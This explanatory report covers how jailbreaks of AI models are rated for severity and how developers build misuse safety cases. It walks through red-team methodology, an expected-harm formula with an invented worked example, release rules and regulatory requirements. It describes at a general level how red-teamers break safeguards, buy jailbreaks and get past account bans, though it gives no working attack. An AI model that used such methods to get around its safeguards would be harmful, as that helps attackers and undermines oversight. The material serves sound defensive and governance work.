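Developers already dispute how serious reported jailbreaks are. When an AI researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. That may have been a fair assessment, but under such a definition the developer's view of the harm decides whether a jailbreak has happened. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe similar experiences at FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers.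 They report that the companies listen but contest severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on findings.

Because an assessor can only raise the provisional level, a company cannot score a jailbreak as high and then lower the rating. The rule does not prevent a low score at the start, where the company has the most influence, since a zero for capability gain ends the process. The company also chooses which other models to compare with its own, how hard to try with them and which tasks to use.

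Outsiders with the list of vulnerabilities from Amazon's report could check Anthropic's comparison by running GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 on them. Checking whether the technique works on harder problems is more difficult because it requires the technique itself and, ideally, access to the model without its safeguards, neither of which a developer can safely publish.

That is an argument for an independent assessor who can work in confidence. Government testing bodies such as AISI and CAISI are the obvious candidates, and Anthropic has promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. It has also promised designated government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards before release. But a government can also be a party to the dispute, as the June order shows. It would help if two assessors, one of them outside both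 the company and the government that regulates it, scored each serious jailbreak separately and published their scores. Frequent large disagreements would suggest that the criteria are too vague.

The same people could also score old cases whose consequences are now known, to check whether the levels track real harm. Ordinary software has a long record of which flaws attackers went on to exploit. Jailbreaks have hardly any such record, so nobody can yet say whether a CJS-3 is several times worse than a CJS-2.

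Government criteria are still hard to see. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the White House decided not to release the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it contains a threshold for jailbreaks, or whether Amazon's finding would have crossed it.

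### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the system as similar to CVSS and says it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

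That description doesn't establish what the Forum changed, including whether discoverability is still a separate score, is now part of ease of deployment or has been dropped. Dropping it would keep a jailbreak's rating from jumping when someone published it, and would prevent a company from getting a lower rating by keeping a dangerous technique secret. But it would also make the rating less useful for deciding what to fix now, since a published jailbreak is more urgent than an identical one that only one researcher knows.

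The Forum's involvement makes leading companies more likely to use the same terms. But the grading would be only partly independent, because the system would rate the Forum members' own models.

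## A worked safety case: from attack results to a release decision

A severity rating describes one jailbreak, but whether the developer should offer the model at all also depends on how many people might attack it, how hard they would try and how much the model would help them. A safety case considers these factors together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable.

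Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to give bad actors serious help, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could give such help and argues that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

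*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for an imaginary developer that offers an online chatbot. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the chatbot does not raise the expected harm above some threshold, such as a number of deaths per year.

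### From hours to expected harm

The developer starts with a red-team test. Experts write harmful requests that represent the steps an attacker would need help with. Red-teamers try to get answers by any method they like, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). This gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent.

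The argument holds only if the red-teamers are better at breaking safeguards than real novices. The developer therefore hires people with a record of doing so, pays them for successes and makes sure they own no shares in the company. They can search the internet for jailbreaks, buy them, and try the easiest requests first.

Real bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when the system would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

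The next step turns hours into harm. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across people who give up at different points. The developer calculates R once for a world without the chatbot and once for a world with the protected chatbot. The difference is the uplift, U. (The published formula for the first case contains the success curve for an unprotected chatbot, apparently by mistake.)

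Nobody can measure p(t) for the protected chatbot directly, so the developer takes the curve for an unprotected one and delays it:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r answers past the safeguards. Suppose a novice would make 5 requests a day for 30 days. If getting those 150 answers past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 50 days instead of 30, and some novices will have given up by then.

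With a universal jailbreak, most of the extra time comes before the first answer and later answers add almost none, whereas with narrow jailbreaks E(r) keeps rising. U can be negative if the safeguards add more time than the answers save. A cautious developer would treat a negative result as zero, because attackers can always carry on without the chatbot.

The calculation supports a release only if the requests are representative, the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and the developer keeps the safeguards in place. The most demanding condition is that the chatbot could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices in the way the developer has modelled. The calculation does not cover skilled criminals or state agencies, so the developer has to show separately that the chatbot would add little to what they can do.

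### An invented example: 100 hours or 5

The following example uses a simpler version of the model, in which anyone who gets past the safeguards gets all the help and everyone else gets none. This roughly fits a universal jailbreak. All the numbers are invented:

- Each year, 100 people begin a serious attempt at a particular kind of mass-casualty attack.
- They make one attempt per hour to break the safeguards. Each attempt has a 10% chance of getting their account banned, and opening a new account takes 10 hours. Bans therefore double the average time needed.
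- Of the 100 people, 75 would spend at least 5 hours getting past the safeguards, 60 would spend at least 10, 6 would spend at least 100, and 2 would spend at least 200.
- The chatbot's help raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, an increase of 0.2 percentage points.
- The developer's limit is 0.01 additional attacks per year, or one per century.

If N is the number of attackers, S is the share who persist for long enough, and Δ is the added chance of success, then

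additional attacks per year = N · S · Δ.

| | Safeguards take 100 hours to break | Safeguards take 5 hours to break |
|---|---|---|
| Average time including bans | 200 hours | 10 hours |
| Attackers who persist that long | 2 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Added chance of success for each | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Additional attacks per year | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| Equivalent to one every | 250 years | 8 years |
| Below the limit of 0.01? | Yes | No |

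Cutting the time needed to break the safeguards 20-fold raised the expected harm 30-fold. The whole increase comes from the share of attackers who would persist long enough, since the number of attackers and the added chance of success are the same in both columns. If 20 people instead of 2 were willing to spend 200 hours, the safeguards that take 100 hours to break would also fail the test, at 0.04 attacks per year. The expected harm with safeguards that take 5 hours to break would then be only three times as high.

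The value of an extra hour of resistance depends on how many attackers would give up during that hour. A red team can't measure that number because its members are paid to continue.

In this example, bans help more when the safeguards are stronger. Without bans, the stronger safeguards would delay attackers by only 100 hours, 6 people would persist, and the expected harm would be 0.012 attacks per year, just over the limit. Bans reduce this by two-thirds. With the weaker safeguards, bans reduce the harm by only a fifth, from 0.15 to 0.12, because attackers make too few attempts to attract many bans.

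### Keeping the estimate true after release

The 100 hours apply to someone who has to find the jailbreak. If that person posts it online, the next attacker may need only minutes. An estimate made before release can therefore quickly become wrong, so Clymer and colleagues have their developer continue red-teaming for as long as the model is available. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice, and retrains the model and its classifiers every day on the jailbreaks it discovers. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

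To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices needed a long time to turn the model's help into an attack. They assumed that news of the jailbreak would not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic.

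In the invented example, suppose a published jailbreak cuts the time to break the stronger safeguards from 100 hours to 5. Each day at the new rate adds as much expected harm as 30 days at the old one. The year's total is about 0.014 attacks if the developer takes a month to repair the safeguards, which is over the limit of 0.01, and about 0.006 if the repair takes a week. The developer has about 19 days before the total reaches the limit.

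This version assumes that attackers benefit as soon as they get past the safeguards, so it is too pessimistic about a biological weapon that takes months to make. It is more accurate for a cyberattack that takes an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that happen this quickly, and they leave the problem open.

Restricting access reduces the number of attackers instead of slowing them down. If identity checks and vetting kept out 95 of the 100 would-be attackers, even the safeguards that take 5 hours to break would pass, at 0.006 attacks per year. That assumes the 5 who remain are no more persistent or skilled than the rest, which may well be false. Vetting also shuts out many honest users.

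Monitoring improves both of the other measures because it helps the developer find accounts to ban and can reveal a new jailbreak in use before anyone reports it, so repair can start sooner. A developer with weak safeguards can therefore still release a model to a small, closely watched group. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, similarly treats testing before release as a guide to setting release conditions and designing safeguards.

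### Three rules for the same results

A developer could apply at least three rules to these results. It could refuse to release the model while there is any known way to break the safeguards. It could release the model if the expected harm is below a fixed limit. Or it could release the model if doing so adds little to the harm attackers can already do with other tools.

The table applies each rule to three situations. In the third, a rival's equally capable model is already available and also takes 5 hours to break.

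| Situation | No known break | Expected harm below 0.01 | Little added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours to break, no similar model available | Refuse | Release | Release |
| 5 hours to break, no similar model available | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5 hours to break, similar model available | Refuse | Refuse | Release |

Under the first rule, safeguards that take 100 hours to break count the same as safeguards that take 5. The rule also gives developers a reason to test less, since a company that tests for an afternoon and finds nothing may release its model. A strict version would halt nearly all releases of leading models, as Anthropic argued over Fable 5.

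Yet the first rule suits decisions where a single answer could enable a catastrophe, or where the developer couldn't withdraw the model afterwards, because there would be no time to learn from a mistake. A practical version would apply only to breaks that give dangerous help, and would require a stated amount of searching by a team that has shown it can find planted weaknesses. The rule also works well after release, when finding such a break would lead the developer to close off the dangerous capability until it has repaired the break.

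The second rule suits a model that runs on the developer's servers and could help with harms that take weeks or months to carry out, because the developer can then measure, monitor and respond. For catastrophic harms, the developer should compare the limit with a high estimate of the risk, not its best guess.

Used alone, the third rule is the least suitable for high stakes, because small increases in danger can add up, as they can with open-weight releases. It makes more sense for a model no more capable than tools anyone can download, because withholding it would prevent little harm.

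The difference between the second and third rules depends on the baseline. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist without the chatbot. If that baseline includes a rival's easily broken model, their calculation becomes a version of the third rule.

Companies use different baselines to judge how much a model helps an attacker. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), Amazon's threshold for hacking counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so the baseline rises as those tools improve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed.

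### What the law and company policies require

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose high-impact capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, including conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that providers should do this particularly before first putting a model on the market. It says they may use internal or independent external testers, and should continue to assess and reduce the risks afterwards.

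Article 55 makes testing compulsory, but it does not set an attack budget or a result at which a provider must withhold the model, so it does not determine which of the three rules to use. A company could run a fixed list of old jailbreaks or hire specialists for a thousand hours and describe either as adversarial testing, although the first would be hard to defend as state of the art.

Companies decide much of the detail themselves. Twelve of them published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

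In that document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above acceptable levels. It also promises to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that justification. These promises are close to the second rule and to a safety case. OpenAI counts harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but it defines its risk tiers mainly by what a model can do, not by how many such incidents it expects.

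The Frontier Model Forum reports that capability thresholds are the most common kind for cyber risk, because risk thresholds are hard to apply reliably. Companies often set the capability threshold at "significant" or "meaningful" help, but the Forum says there is no agreement on what those terms mean.

The release of Astra shows how much this leaves to judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model with High capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, for its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters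 report, says the company planned to start with a limited group of users, had made the model harder to use for harmful hacking, and would monitor it for signs that it had broken through its safeguards. These measures are sensible, but an outsider can't tell from the word "sufficiently" how many hours of attack the safeguards should withstand.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The proposal addressed what might go wrong during training, not jailbreaks by customers.

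In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model from training to release. The model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. Such a review is a natural point to require a safety case, but it doesn't by itself determine how strong the evidence must be, and the company's leaders still decide whether to accept it.

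The British government has not gone as far as the EU. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute wanted to help the industry develop technical standards but did not seek to impose requirements.

### Precise formulas and expert guesses

The main objection to this kind of safety case is that its weakest inputs are guesses. A red team can measure how long the safeguards hold, and capability tests give some evidence about how useful the model's answers are. But the number of attackers, their persistence and the damage they would do are estimates based on expert judgement. Because the final risk estimate is calculated by multiplying these inputs together, it is also a guess, and a precise figure such as 0.004 attacks per year may make it seem more reliable than it is.

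If the number of attackers, the share who persist and the added chance of success in the invented example could each be three times too high or too low, the estimate for the stronger safeguards would range from about 0.00015 to 0.11 attacks per year, or from one every 7,000 years to one every 9 years. The limit of one per century is well inside that range.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution whenever the conclusion depends heavily on its details. They suggest choosing pessimistic values, but warn that too much pessimism would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Because the three inputs are multiplied together, tripling each one raises the estimate 27-fold, enough to block models that are well within the limit.

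They reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A company that releases an AI model without doing this calculation still makes assumptions about how many attackers there are and how soon they give up. Writing those assumptions down lets other people challenge them.

The calculation can support some conclusions even when its inputs are poor. The 30-fold difference between the two sets of safeguards doesn't depend on the number of attackers or on how much the model helps them, so a developer can use it to compare safeguards. In this example, the calculation also gives a fairly solid reason to withhold the chatbot with weak safeguards, but a much weaker reason to release the other. The weaker safeguards still fail if any two of the three guesses are three times too high, while the stronger ones stop passing if just one guess is three times too low.

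A developer can also work backwards from the limit. The stronger safeguards pass as long as fewer than 5 of the 100 attackers would spend 200 hours on them. Experts may find it easier to judge whether 5 is plausible than to estimate the number from scratch.

Better evidence could replace some of the guesses. Researchers can run a controlled trial in which one group of novices gets an AI model and another gets only existing tools. Comparing how well the two groups do on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks would narrow the estimate of how much the model helps. Outsiders can also check the developer's measurements. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

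Neither approach would reveal how many people want to carry out a mass-casualty attack or how many hours they would spend on a jailbreak, because such people are rare and don't take part in studies. A developer can at least publish the values it used for these inputs, so that people who disagree can substitute their own. Clymer and colleagues have put an interactive version of their model online for this purpose.
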